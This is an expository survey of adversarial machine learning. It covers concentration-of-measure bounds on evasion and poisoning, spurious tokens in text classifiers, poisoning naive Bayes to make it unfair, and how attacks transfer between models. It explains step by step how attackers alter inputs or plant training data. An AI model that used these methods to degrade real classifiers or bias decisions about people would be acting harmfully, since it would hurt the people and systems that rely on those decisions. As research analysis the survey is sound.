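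They also give two reasons why the lower bound might not apply to photographs. The noise in real images may be smaller than in the Gaussian model. A method might also work for the particular patterns that occur in the world while failing for most others, for example if its designers built knowledge of images into it.

### Changing about the square root of n features

In *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) studied an attacker more like a spammer, who changes a limited number of features but can give each one any possible value. Earlier theorems had shown that suitable changes exist, and Mahloujifar and Mahmoody asked whether a defender could rely on those changes being too hard to compute.

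Ten thousand tosses of a fair coin illustrate why the changes exist. Suppose a classifier errs whenever there are at least 5,064 heads, which happens about 10% of the time. The number of heads is usually within 100 of 5,000, so turning about 64 tails into heads causes an error in a typical sequence, and about 180 are enough for 99% of all sequences. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure. If a set of outcomes has a reasonable share of the total probability, almost every other outcome differs from some member of the set in only about $\sqrt{n}$ of $n$ independent coordinates. This holds however complicated the classifier that produces the set.

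Mahloujifar and Mahmoody proved that an attacker can find such changes in polynomial time. If the classifier's error rate is $\mu$, the attacker can raise it to $\rho$ by changing on average at most

$$\frac{2}{\mu}\sqrt{n \ln\frac{2}{1-\rho}}$$

features. The attacker goes through the features in order:

1. For each value the feature could take, estimate how likely the classifier would be to err if the remaining features were random. The attacker does this by sampling many random completions and checking the classifier's answers.
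2. If some value raises this probability by at least a small step $\tau$, roughly $\mu/\sqrt{n}$, switch to that value.
3. If no value does, but the present one lowers the probability by more than $\tau$, replace it with one that doesn't.
4. Otherwise, leave the feature alone.

Each change raises the probability of error by about $\tau$ on average, and a probability can't exceed 1, so the expected number of changes is at most about $1/\tau$. The features that the attacker leaves alone each move the probability up or down by at most $\tau$, with no overall tendency to lower it. These small random steps rarely add up to a fall from $\mu$ to 0. After the last feature, the classifier either errs or doesn't, so the probability must end at 0 or 1, and it almost always ends at 1.

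The formula gives a weak guarantee unless $n$ is very large. With a million features and an initial error rate of 10%, the attacker can raise the error rate to 99% by changing about 46,000 features, or 4.6% of them. With an initial error rate of 1%, the figure is 46%, and if there are fewer than about 212,000 features, the formula allows more changes than there are features. The proof's limit on the running time grows like $n^{12}$, so "polynomial time" doesn't mean practical here. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) later proved optimal bounds for attacks measured by the number of features changed, and considered smaller initial error rates, such as $1/n$.

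The theorem also defines success differently from most work on adversarial examples. The attacker succeeds if the classifier is wrong about the changed input, even if the changes have altered its true class.

### A mixture of two classes is not a product

Mahloujifar and Mahmoody's evasion theorem requires a product distribution, meaning that the features are independent across all inputs. Naive Bayes data usually don't satisfy this condition because they are a mixture of two classes. In the four-word example, "free" and "winner" are correlated across all mail even if they are independent within each class.

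The theorem therefore doesn't apply directly to such a mixture, but the argument still works within one class. Spam alone has a product distribution in this example, and the underlying concentration result covers any yes-or-no property of a product distribution. If a filter misses a share $\mu$ of spam, the same procedure can alter most other spam messages so that the filter delivers them, with the same limit on the average number of changes. The limit then depends on the error rate within the class. At an error rate of 0.05%, which naive Bayes has on Tsipras and colleagues' data, the limit rules nothing out unless there are far more than 10,000 features.

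### Poisoning any learner

For poisoning, the coordinates are whole training examples instead of features. If a learner receives $m$ examples drawn independently, the training set has a product distribution even when the features within each example depend on one another. For example, a photograph with thousands of correlated pixels is a single coordinate.

Suppose a learner misclassifies a particular input with probability $\mu$ over the random choice of its $m$ training examples. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody proved that an attacker can raise this probability to $\rho$ by replacing on average at most $(2/\mu)\sqrt{m \ln(2/(1-\rho))}$ examples. The replacements all have correct labels, and the attacker chooses each one without seeing later examples. A similar attack makes the learner unlikely to produce a classifier with a low overall error rate.

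This covers any deterministic learner that runs in polynomial time, including naive Bayes and any neural network whose random starting weights are fixed in advance. The attacker only needs to run the learner on many possible training sets and check the results, without knowing how it works. For naive Bayes, each run means recounting the training data, but a large network would have to be retrained a huge number of times.

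Because the theorem is so general, its bounds are weak for any particular learner. With 10,000 training emails and a message that the filter gets wrong 10% of the time, it allows the attacker about 4,600 replacements. Nelson and colleagues seriously damaged SpamBayes by adding only 101 emails. If the learner classifies an input correctly whichever examples it receives, $\mu$ is zero and the theorem doesn't guarantee that an attack on that input will succeed.

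### Real images do not have independent pixels

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar colours, so real images don't fit any of these models exactly. This matters most for the evasion theorem, which assumes that every feature varies independently. But concentration can also occur without independence. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) describes similar results for points spread evenly over a sphere. Each point's coordinates are dependent because their squares must add up to a fixed total, yet most points still lie close to one that the classifier puts in another class.

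A more serious objection is that images of one class may not be spread out. According to *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026), these impossibility results no longer apply if each class is concentrated in a small part of the space of possible images. For a robust classifier to be possible, the classes must also lie far enough apart. Checking both conditions for natural images is generally intractable, so the theory can't settle whether adversarial images are inevitable.

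Schmidt and colleagues object to a related theorem that gives limits for every classifier. The researchers who proved it pointed out that it applies to human vision too, but people easily recognize many of the images that fool current models. Tsipras and colleagues add that such limits don't explain why adversarial training makes networks so much more robust.

### When does robustness cost accuracy?

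For the models it studies, *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) attributes the conflict between accuracy and robustness entirely to features that are useful but not robust, and shows that the conflict would disappear without them.

Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, gives a formula that makes this concrete. The attacker can move the input in any direction, up to a fixed total distance. If feature $i$ is independent of the others, with mean $\mu_i y$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$, the best weights are proportional to

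$$\frac{\mu_i}{\sigma_i^2} \;\text{ without an attack} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\mu_i}{\sigma_i^2 + \tau} \;\text{ with one}$$

where $\tau$ (unrelated to the earlier uses of the letter) grows with the distance the attacker can cover. If all the variances are equal, both formulas give the same classifier up to a constant factor. Naive Bayes is then the best choice with or without an attack.

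The conflict can appear when the variances differ, even with only two independent features. Suppose feature A has mean $\pm 1$ and variance 1, and feature B has mean $\pm 0.2$ and variance 0.01. Naive Bayes gives B 20 times the weight of A because B's variance is so small, and the classifier is right 98.7% of the time. But B's two means are only 0.4 apart, so an attacker who can move the input a distance of 0.54 reduces accuracy to 0.5%. The best robust classifier gives A about 2.5 times the weight of B and is right 86% of the time on ordinary inputs and 69% under attack.

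For small attacks, *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) limits how far the boundary of a robust classifier can be from that of the best ordinary one. If the family of available classifiers is rich enough, the distance is at most of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, or of order $\varepsilon$ when the ordinary boundary is regular enough. This doesn't contradict Tsipras and colleagues, whose result concerns the share of correct answers. In their example, a shift of 0.01 also lowers the accuracy of naive Bayes by less than one percentage point. The larger shift of 0.06 is still small in each feature, but over 10,000 features it moves the input a distance of 6.

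Frank (2024) found in *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* that, for data with a single feature, the boundary of the best robust classifier often lies within $\varepsilon$ of the ordinary classifier's boundary. Several classifiers can also be equally robust but differ in ordinary accuracy, so choosing the most accurate of them could reduce the loss of accuracy. With only one feature, however, an attacker can't combine thousands of small shifts.

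The conflict also depends on whether a model must withstand every change of a given size or only most of them. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) studies the weaker requirement. In linear regression with independent Gaussian features, the error it adds vanishes as the number of features grows, while the error added by full robustness doesn't. The example with 10,000 weak features illustrates why. If each shift of 0.06 had a random direction, the shifts would typically change the naive Bayes score by about 0.4, compared with 36 when they all point towards the wrong class.

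### Does robustness always take more data?

Hanneke and Shaeiri's *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (September 2026) proves a result that seems to contradict Schmidt and colleagues. The result is about how many examples a learner needs to do well on every possible distribution of data, given a family of classifiers to compete with. Up to a constant factor, this number is the same with and without an attacker, whatever changes the attacker can make.

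The results are consistent because one concerns the worst case and the other a particular distribution. For linear scores with $d$ features, learning on the hardest distributions takes a number of examples proportional to $d$, even without an attacker. On Schmidt and colleagues' much easier Gaussian data, one example is enough for ordinary accuracy and roughly $\sqrt{d}$ are enough for robust accuracy, still fewer than $d$. So robustness can take many more examples on easy data without raising the number needed in the worst case.

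Hanneke and Shaeiri's method trains many classifiers, each on a random half of the examples, and combines them by vote. Each is trained to make as few errors as possible on the attacked versions of its own training examples. The combined classifier might not belong to the original family, but earlier work had shown that in some cases no method restricted to that family can learn to be robust.

The additional examples don't need labels either. *Robust Alignment* (2026) shows that in the Gaussian model, a number of unlabelled examples proportional to $\sqrt{d}$ can close the gap. This is plausible because the classifier above, trained on one labelled example, was over 99.9% accurate on ordinary inputs. It could label the other examples almost perfectly, and averaging them using those labels would then give robust weights.

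Having enough examples doesn't guarantee that a computer can find a robust classifier in reasonable time. For inputs whose features are independent standard Gaussians, *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026) gives a method whose running time nearly matches that of a well-known method for learning without robustness. The running time is polynomial in the number of features if the target accuracy and the limit on the complexity of the classifier's boundary are fixed. The guarantee also extends to some distributions with dependent features, under an additional mathematical assumption.

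## Do results proved for naive Bayes hold for other classifiers?

Attackers don't choose which classifier they face, so a theorem about naive Bayes is more useful if it also holds for logistic regression, decision trees or neural networks. Sometimes the proof also applies to another model. Sometimes only the same attack works against it, with no theorem to explain why. And sometimes the other model is merely easy to fool too, perhaps for a different reason.

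Two studies prove results for naive Bayes and then test other models. *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* (Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues, 2021) attributes adversarial examples in text and DNA to words and symbols that look informative by chance. *Adversarial Bias* (Chan and Tong, 2025) proves that poisoning can make naive Bayes classify people only by a protected characteristic, such as gender.

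### Words that look informative by chance

A feature unrelated to the class can still get a nonzero weight by chance from the training sample, as the coin-toss feature did earlier. Suppose "definitely" gets a positive weight this way in a set of reviews and "certainly" does not. An attacker can then replace "certainly" with "definitely" to raise a review's positive score without changing its meaning. Kuleshov and colleagues call a token (a word or other symbol) spurious when it is unrelated to the class but its estimated weight exceeds a threshold $\gamma$.

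The expected number of spurious tokens follows from the size of the counting errors. Let a word have the same probability $p$ in both classes, and let the training text contain $D$ words, half in each class. The estimate of $p$ from one class then has variance $2p(1-p)/D$. A small error $e$ in the estimate changes its logarithm by about $e/p$, so the logarithm has variance $2(1-p)/(Dp)$. The word's weight is the difference between two such logarithms, one per class, and their variances add:

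$$\sigma^2 = \frac{4}{D}\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)$$

The weight roughly follows a bell curve with mean zero, so it exceeds $\gamma$ with probability $1 - \Phi(\gamma/\sigma)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most $z$. With $V$ uninformative words, the expected number of spurious ones is

$$V\left(1 - \Phi(\gamma/\sigma)\right)$$

Kuleshov and colleagues derive this variance in their proof but use only a quarter of it, $\frac{1}{D}(\frac{1}{p} - 1)$, in the result. This is valid because a smaller variance can only lower the count, but it makes the formula a weak lower bound.

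If 10 million words of training text include 100,000 distinct uninformative words, each with probability 0.00001, the quartered variance gives a $\sigma$ of 0.1. A weight of 0.3 is then three standard deviations from zero, and the formula gives about 135 spurious words. With the full variance, $\sigma$ is 0.2 and the formula gives about 6,700. A coin-toss calculation supports the larger figure. Each word occurs about 100 times, and its weight exceeds 0.3 if at least 58 of those occurrences are in the positive class. The probability of at least 58 heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin is 6.7%. The 6,700 words are those that wrongly look like signs of a positive review, and about as many others will look like signs of a negative one.

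Real text probably produces more accidents than the formula predicts, because the occurrences of a rare word cluster in a few documents instead of being spread independently. More data helps with any given word, and with 100 million words of text, the expected number in the example falls to about 0.1. But a larger collection also contains new rare words, and their weights are unreliable.

### From a spurious weight to a wrong verdict

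The argument so far concerns only the training sample and holds for any classifier trained on it. To reach a conclusion about attacks, Kuleshov and colleagues assume that adding a spurious token to an input, or replacing another token with it, raises the score of the attacker's chosen class by at least $\gamma$.

In naive Bayes, adding a token always satisfies the assumption because the score rises by the token's weight. Replacing a token doesn't always satisfy it. If the old word has a weight of 0.2 and the new one 0.35, the score rises by only 0.15. The paper's proof about synonyms avoids this problem by using the difference between the two weights. The paper also extends the assumption to other linear models, but this needs more justification. Logistic regression learns its weights jointly, so it may give a small weight even to a word that is unbalanced in the sample.

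Whether most spurious tokens influence a neural network's predictions is an empirical question. Kuleshov and colleagues write that their experiments show they do. But those experiments measure accuracy after a search for harmful substitutions, and they don't sort the substituted words into spurious and informative ones. One could test this directly by generating text with known probabilities, training a network on it, and inserting words whose correct weight is zero.

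Their second proposition limits how many spurious words an attacker must add. Suppose an input has $L$ words, a share $r$ of them informative, each with signal strength at most $\eta$. With probability at least $1 - \rho$, the attacker needs at most

$$\left\lceil \frac{rL\eta}{\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\rho^{1/V})} \right\rceil$$

insertions. The numerator is the total evidence for the true class. The denominator is a weight that the most spurious of the $V$ words will exceed with probability $1 - \rho$.

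A review of 100 words might contain ten informative words, each twice as common in the true class as in the other. Each adds $\log 2 = 0.69$, for a total of 6.93. With the vocabulary above and $\rho = 0.05$, the best spurious word has a weight of at least 0.40 under the quartered variance, so 18 insertions are enough to outweigh the informative words. Under the full variance, the weight is at least 0.80 and nine insertions are enough.

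For this to work, $\eta$ has to be an upper limit on what an informative word adds to the log-odds. But the paper's main text defines it by the condition $\eta < p_{ly}/p_{ly'}$, which makes it a lower limit on the raw ratio of the word's probabilities in the two classes. A lower limit can't bound the total evidence, because some informative words might be a thousand times as common in their own class as in the other. The formula also needs the logarithm of the ratio, so entering a raw ratio of 2 gives 50 insertions instead of 18. The proof in the appendix uses an upper limit on the log-ratio, and the formula makes sense with that definition.

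The proof also assumes that the attacker can repeat the best word, or that the next-best words are nearly as good. Repetition works against multinomial naive Bayes, but the version in the experiments counts each word only once per document.

A third proposition covers synonyms. Suppose each of the 90 uninformative words in the review has 20 uninformative synonyms and the attacker may replace ten words. The formula gives a minimum probability of success of practically zero with the quartered variance and about 78% with the full variance. Even the second figure is too high, because the proof treats the 20 possible swaps for a word as independent when they all remove the same word. Correcting this lowers the minimum to about 18%. A real attacker would do better, because the proof requires each of the ten swaps to supply at least a tenth of the total, while in practice a few large gains can make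 up for smaller ones.

### Tests on text, DNA and graphs

Kuleshov and colleagues attacked every model with the same search. At each step, the search tries every allowed replacement at every position and keeps the one that most favors the wrong class. It stops when the model gives the wrong class a probability of at least 90%, when half the symbols have been replaced, or when no allowed replacement remains. In text, the allowed replacements for a word were up to 20 words with a similar meaning and the same part of speech.

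A gene encodes a protein in three-letter units of DNA called codons. Several codons can stand for the same building block, which makes them exact synonyms, so swapping one for another leaves the protein unchanged. The task was to distinguish stretches of mouse genes from copies in which the researchers had randomly changed half the letters.

The networks were an LSTM, which reads a sequence one step at a time, and convolutional networks, which look for short patterns in words or characters. The table gives accuracy before and after the attack:

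| Task | Naive Bayes | LSTM | Convolutional network | Deep character network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 97.1% → 15.1% | 99.1% → 39.8% | 99.7% → 64.5% | not reported |
| Yelp reviews | 88.0% → 44.5% | 94.7% → 33.2% | 94.2% → 34.5% | 94.9% → 49.8% |
| Fake news | 90.7% → 51.0% | 93.1% → 30.0% | 96.0% → 79.6% | 93.4% → 11.0% |
| Mouse DNA | 88.5% → 8.7% | 94.6% → 8.9% | 90.8% → 8.0% | not reported |

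The search replaced about 10% of the words in a text on average. Random replacements had little effect on most models, so the damage came from the choice of words. Naive Bayes was the easiest to fool on spam, but the LSTM ended up less accurate than naive Bayes on reviews and news.

Some edits changed the meaning of the text. People who compared 500 Yelp reviews with their edited versions gave 93 of the pairs one of the two lowest scores on a five-point similarity scale. Faulty substitutions in news articles included "republican Obama" for "republican Trump" and "isis filming" for "isis shooting".

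In one Yelp review, replacing "garbage" with "junk" and the restaurant name "Roberto" with "Enrico" cut naive Bayes's probability that the review was negative from 90% to 18%. The model's weights for these words could be accidents of the sample, but they could equally well reflect real patterns if reviewers often complain about a restaurant called Roberto's or write cheerfully about junk food. Kuleshov and colleagues acknowledge that words with several meanings, or with hidden but real links to a class, can produce adversarial examples too.

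The DNA result is strong evidence that the attack exploits real patterns. The naive Bayes model counts four-letter substrings, so it has only 256 features, and it learned from 100,000 sequences. Even if those sequences averaged just 100 letters, each substring would occur about 38,000 times and its weight would have a standard error of about 0.01. A spurious weight of 0.3 would be 29 standard errors from zero, so there should be no spurious tokens. Yet the attack cut accuracy from 88.5% to 8.7% by changing only about 5% of the letters. The likelier explanation is ordinary evasion. Real gene sequences differ slightly from scrambled ones in many ways, one changed letter affects up to four overlapping substrings, and the attacker adds up the effects.

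Spurious tokens also can't explain the paper's results on protein graphs, because the attack only renumbered the nodes and added no tokens. The renumbering cut a network's accuracy from 65.4% to 30.1% on one data set and from 68.9% to 21.2% on another. The network was vulnerable because its output depended on the nodes' arbitrary order, and a classifier that ignored the order would be immune to this attack.

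### Poisoning naive Bayes until only the group matters

Chan and Tong study an attacker who adds training examples to make a classifier unfair. Each person has a group $S$, a label $Y$ and other features $x_1, \dots, x_K$, where $S$ and $Y$ are either 0 or 1. Label 1 is the positive outcome, and group 1 is the one that receives it more often in the clean data.

They measure unfairness in two ways. The statistical parity difference is the gap between the groups in how often the classifier predicts the positive label. The equalized odds difference, which compares people with the same true label, is the larger of the gap in true-positive rates and the gap in false-positive rates. Both measures run from 0 to 1, and both equal 1 if the classifier predicts label 1 for everyone in group 1 and label 0 for everyone in group 0.

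To produce that behaviour, the attacker adds people whose label matches their group number and whose other features are random. For someone in group $s$, naive Bayes then compares the labels by multiplying three factors:

$$\frac{P(Y{=}s)}{P(Y{=}1{-}s)} \times \frac{P(S{=}s \mid Y{=}s)}{P(S{=}s \mid Y{=}1{-}s)} \times \prod_{i=1}^{K} \frac{P(x_i \mid Y{=}s)}{P(x_i \mid Y{=}1{-}s)}$$

1. The attacker chooses how many people to add to each group so that the two labels become equally common. The first factor is then exactly 1.
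2. Among people with label $s$, the share from group $s$ approaches 1 as the poison accumulates. Among people with the other label it approaches 0, because the attacker never adds anyone from group $s$ with that label. The second factor grows without limit.
3. The random features swamp the real patterns, so each feature's distribution becomes the same under both labels. The third factor approaches 1.

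With enough poison, the product exceeds 1 for every possible person, and the classifier predicts by group alone.

The theorem assumes an unlimited budget, and the attack can require many poisoned records. Suppose there are 400 clean records, 100 for each combination of group and label, and the attacker adds $k$ poisoned records per group. The second factor, the one for group, is then $1 + k/100$. Suppose also that there are ten other yes-or-no features, each present in 80% of people with label 1 and 20% of people with label 0. For someone in group 1 who has none of the ten, these features initially give odds of about a million to one against label 1. With 400 poisoned records, as many as the clean ones, the group factor is only 3, while the features still give odds of about 490 to 1 against. The group outweighs the features for every possible person only after about 1,730 poisoned records,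 more than four times the number of clean ones.

The theorem allows unlimited poison, which also makes it less specific to naive Bayes than it looks. If the label equals the group number in nearly all the training data and is unrelated to anything else, almost any reasonable learner will pick up that rule. A decision tree would need a single split. Even a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the labels of the most similar training examples, would find mostly poisoned neighbours if the features can take only finitely many values. The theorem doesn't give the amount of poison a particular case requires, but naive Bayes makes this easy to calculate. Chan and Tong leave the theory for other models to future work.

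### The same attack on other models

Chan and Tong tested a more efficient attack than the one in the theorem. The attacker trains a surrogate, a stand-in for the victim's model, and finds real people whose predicted label differs from their group number. The attacker then copies their records, changing the label to match the group, and uses a calculation based on naive Bayes to choose which group to add to at each step. The attacker builds 100 candidate sets of poison this way and picks the one with the best balance of unfairness and accuracy on separate data.

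They tested it on German credit records, a survey of drug use, and COMPAS, a dataset on criminal reoffending, with gender as the protected characteristic. The next table gives results when the poison is the same size as the original data (800, 1,500 and 5,771 records). Each cell lists the changes in statistical parity difference, equalized odds difference and accuracy, in percentage points.

| Model | German credit | Drug use | COMPAS |
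|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian naive Bayes | +27.3, +45.3, −41.0 | +77.6, +82.5, −40.5 | +77.6, +77.5, −41.9 |
| Logistic regression | +78.2, +82.8, −23.5 | +78.7, +83.4, −24.4 | +76.8, +77.0, −28.1 |
| Decision tree | +63.7, +76.5, −21.5 | +57.5, +72.9, −20.5 | +77.5, +77.5, −30.6 |
| Nearest neighbours | +15.2, +32.4, −18.5 | +67.2, +74.9, −24.9 | +11.4, +15.9, −4.4 |

The attack made all twelve classifiers less fair, and in four of them the equalized odds difference reached its maximum of 1. It had little effect on nearest neighbours with the COMPAS data, which Chan and Tong don't explain. In a nearest-neighbour classifier, group membership is only one part of the distance between two people, so no single factor can grow without limit as it can in naive Bayes. That might explain the COMPAS result, but not why the same method was so vulnerable on the drug data.

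In eleven of the twelve cases, accuracy fell by more than 18 points. Anyone who tested the model before using it would notice such a drop, so it is hard to see the attack as stealthy, as the paper describes it. The loss is partly a result of the attack's goal, which is a classifier that predicts by group alone. According to the paper's figures for each group, such a classifier would be right for about 62% of people in the German data, 59% in the drug data and 51% in COMPAS. An attacker can't reach the theorem's endpoint and keep a classifier accurate unless group membership predicts the label well.

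Oddly, naive Bayes lost the most accuracy on every data set, and on the German data it was also less unfair after the attack than the theorem might suggest. It can't have been predicting by group alone there, because that would have given 62% accuracy, and a fall of 41 points to 62% would have to start at 103%. The theorem concerns discrete features and unlimited random poison, while the experiment used Gaussian naive Bayes and a limited number of copied records.

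An older method, which plants relabelled examples chosen at random, did nearly as well against logistic regression on COMPAS. It raised the statistical parity difference by 60.8 points and lowered accuracy by 13.4 points, about half the drop caused by the new attack. Against decision trees and nearest neighbours, the older methods mostly had little effect or made the classifiers fairer by one of the measures. The new attack's main advantage is therefore that it works on different kinds of models, though none of those tested was a neural network.

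In Chan and Tong's experiments, the same attack also works on logistic regression and decision trees. Poisoned data constructed as in the proof, with labels that match the group, produces the predicted unfairness in both. The evidence is weaker for the networks in Kuleshov and colleagues' study. The same search also fools them, but it could succeed through any weakness, so its success doesn't show that spurious tokens are the cause.

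### Do examples made for one model fool another?

Attack transfer is a stricter test than running the search again, because the attacker has to reuse the same altered inputs. Kuleshov and colleagues measured it on Yelp reviews. Each row of the table shows the accuracy of all four models on reviews edited to fool one of them:

| Reviews edited to fool | Naive Bayes | LSTM | Convolutional network | Deep character network |
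|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 88.0% | 94.7% | 94.2% | 94.9% |
| Naive Bayes | 44.5% | 80.8% | 79.9% | 88.0% |
| LSTM | 81.1% | 33.2% | 85.2% | 91.0% |
| Convolutional network | 78.2% | 82.5% | 34.5% | 90.0% |
| Deep character network | 81.9% | 88.5% | 88.1% | 49.8% |

Editing reviews to fool naive Bayes cut the LSTM's accuracy from 94.7% to 80.8%. Editing them to fool the LSTM itself cut it to 33.2%, so most of the effect didn't transfer. But each network did worse on the reviews edited to fool naive Bayes than on those edited to fool either of the other networks.

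All four models learned from the same reviews, so they could have learned the same chance patterns as well as the same real ones. Training them on separate samples would distinguish the two, since a word that looks positive by chance in one sample usually won't in another. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) did this with handwritten digits, training five models of each type on separate sets of 10,000 images. More than 94% of the examples that fooled one logistic regression model also fooled another, and for deep networks the figure was at least 49%. Chance patterns in a single sample can't explain these rates, but the test used images, and nobody in these studies ran the same test on text.

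Papernot and colleagues also tested transfer between different types of model, though not naive Bayes. Decision trees misclassified between 47% and 89% of the altered images, depending on which model the attacker had targeted, while a deep network misclassified between 0.8% and 38%. The attacks weren't equally strong, because the one aimed at decision trees changed the images far less than the others. In another test, they trained a logistic regression model to imitate online classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, using 800 queries to each. Amazon's classifier then misclassified 96% of the altered images, and Google's misclassified 89%.

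For linear classifiers, there is a short proof that some attacks must transfer. Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2018), in *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions*, consider all linear classifiers that get every training example right. Among them is one that keeps the examples as far as possible from its boundary. Its weights have the form $w^* = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i x_i$, where the labels $y_i$ are $+1$ or $-1$, no $\alpha_i$ is negative, and $\sum_i \alpha_i y_i = 0$. For any other classifier in the family, with weights $w$ and constant $b$,

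$$w \cdot w^* = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i (w \cdot x_i + b) > 0$$

The constant makes no difference because the $\alpha_i y_i$ add up to zero. The sum is positive because every classifier in the family gives each example a score with the right sign. Moving an input against $w^*$ therefore lowers its score in all of them, and moving it far enough changes every classifier's prediction. This includes naive Bayes whenever its score is linear and it classifies all the training data correctly. The theorem doesn't limit how far the attacker has to move the input, so the change may not be small. It also requires features that can take any value, so it doesn't apply to word features.

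Charles and colleagues extend the argument to some simple ReLU networks with one hidden layer that assign a convex set of inputs to one class. Some directions that fool all such networks also fool linear classifiers, but the direction $w^*$ may not fool a network. Consistent with this, adversarial examples made for networks in their experiments on handwritten digits fooled linear classifiers much more often than random noise did. Examples made for linear classifiers fooled networks only slightly more often than noise.

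That is the reverse of the Yelp result, where the linear model produced the edits that transferred best. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, offer a way to think about the conflict. Suppose the attacker can move an input a small distance $\varepsilon$ and picks the best direction against a surrogate. The victim's loss then rises by approximately

$$\varepsilon \,\lVert g \rVert \cos\theta$$

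where $g$ is the gradient of the victim's loss, which measures how sensitive the loss is to each feature, and $\theta$ is the angle between $g$ and the surrogate's gradient. For two linear scores, $\cos\theta$ depends only on the weights. If the surrogate's weights are (3, 4) and the victim's are (4, 3), the cosine is 0.96, so the transferred attack does 96% as much damage as one designed for the victim. Poor alignment of this kind could be why some lists of innocent words worked well against naive Bayes filters and badly against maximum entropy filters.

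The formula applies to any pair of models, linear or not, as long as the changes are small, and it doesn't favour one type of surrogate in advance. Demontis and colleagues found that among models trained by the same method, simpler versions (those with a stronger penalty on complexity) made better surrogates on average. This held for evasion on handwritten digits even when the attacker had only a fifth as much data as the victim. Complex models have a bumpier loss that varies from one training sample to another, so an attack can exploit a quirk of the surrogate. They tested logistic regression, support vector machines, random forests and neural networks, but again not naive Bayes.

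A more recent study, *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* (Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues, 2026), reports strong transfer from a deep network to older methods, but its main comparison is flawed. The researchers altered small colour photographs to fool the network VGG16, then gave them to classifiers that use hand-designed summaries of the edges in an image. When each pixel was changed by up to 4/255 of its range, these classifiers' accuracy fell by between 17% and 59% of its original value.

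Hsain and colleagues tested the classifiers on altered versions of the same photographs they had trained them on. Nearest neighbours was 54.3% accurate on its own training images and 30.4% accurate after the attack, but it was only 26.9% accurate in cross-validation, which tests on images left out of training. Its apparent loss could come entirely from failing to recognize memorized images. The same could be true of the decision tree and one of the two support vector machines, whose accuracy under attack was within three points of their accuracy on unseen images. The linear support vector machine did show a real loss, from 41.3% on unseen images to 27.4% under attack. With changes twice as large, all four classifiers fell well below their accuracy on unseen images. The paper reports no comparison with random noise of the same size, so it isn't clear how much of even these losses comes from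 the attack's design.

A high transfer rate can also mean that both models responded correctly to a meaningful change in the input. *Explaining Deep Learning Models with Constrained Adversarial Examples* (2019) changed loan applicants' details until a neural network reversed its decision. On average, 86.1% of the changed applications also reversed the decision of a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Some of those changes may have made the applicant a better or worse risk in reality, in which case two good models should both reverse their decisions.

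Poisoned training data can also transfer between models. In *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020) designed poison for a substitute model trained on similar data and found that it also made the target model less fair. Their method needs a substitute whose loss changes smoothly with the poison, which excludes decision trees. Chan and Tong's attack has no such requirement, but they leave substitutes that differ from the target model to future work.

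## What carries over to deep networks and language models?

The best reason to expect deep networks to share the weaknesses of naive Bayes is that they also add up many small effects. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy made this argument about image classifiers in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). Suppose a score is linear in $n$ features whose weights have an average size of $m$. An attacker who can change each feature by up to $\varepsilon$ can lower the score by $\varepsilon m n$ by moving every feature in the direction that reduces it. In an image of 28 by 28 pixels, which has 784 features, changing every pixel by a tenth of its range lowers the score as much as moving about 78 pixels of average weight across their whole range.

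Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear that a very simple attack should work. Designers prefer units such as ReLUs because nearly linear networks are easier to train. In the attack, called the fast gradient sign method, the attacker calculates how the loss changes with each pixel and moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. Against a linear score with two classes, no other change of at most $\varepsilon$ per pixel raises the loss more.

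A logistic regression model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6%. Adversarial changes of 0.25 to the pixel values, which range from 0 to 1, raised it to 99%. A maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4% of digits altered this way, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Training the network on randomly altered digits gave it almost no protection, because random changes mostly cancel out. Its error rate under attack stayed between 86% and 90%.

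The linear argument could also explain why attacks transfer between models. If different models learn roughly the same linear rule from the same task, they should make the same mistakes. When the maxout network and a simple linear classifier both misread a digit altered to fool the maxout network, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. A network that responds only to inputs close to particular points agreed with the maxout network in 54.3% of the cases where both were wrong.

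### High dimension is not enough

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the linear argument accounts for growth in the attacker's effect on the score but not for growth in the score itself. Doubling the number of similar features doubles both. They enlarged images of digits from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier on each version. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%, and fooling either one on 99% of the digits took a typical change of about 0.16 per pixel.

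They also constructed a problem on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier ignores the left half. An attacker can change the classification only by turning the right half from black to white or white to black, and the image then belongs to the other class.

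The enlarged digits don't show that dimension is irrelevant, because most of the new pixels repeat information in the old ones. Independent features each add new information. If Tsipras and colleagues' data had only 100 weak features and no strong one, the same shift of 0.06 would lower the accuracy of naive Bayes from 62% to 38%, a much smaller fall than with 10,000. More features can make a classifier very accurate using signals that a small shift reverses, but they don't reduce the shift an attacker needs.

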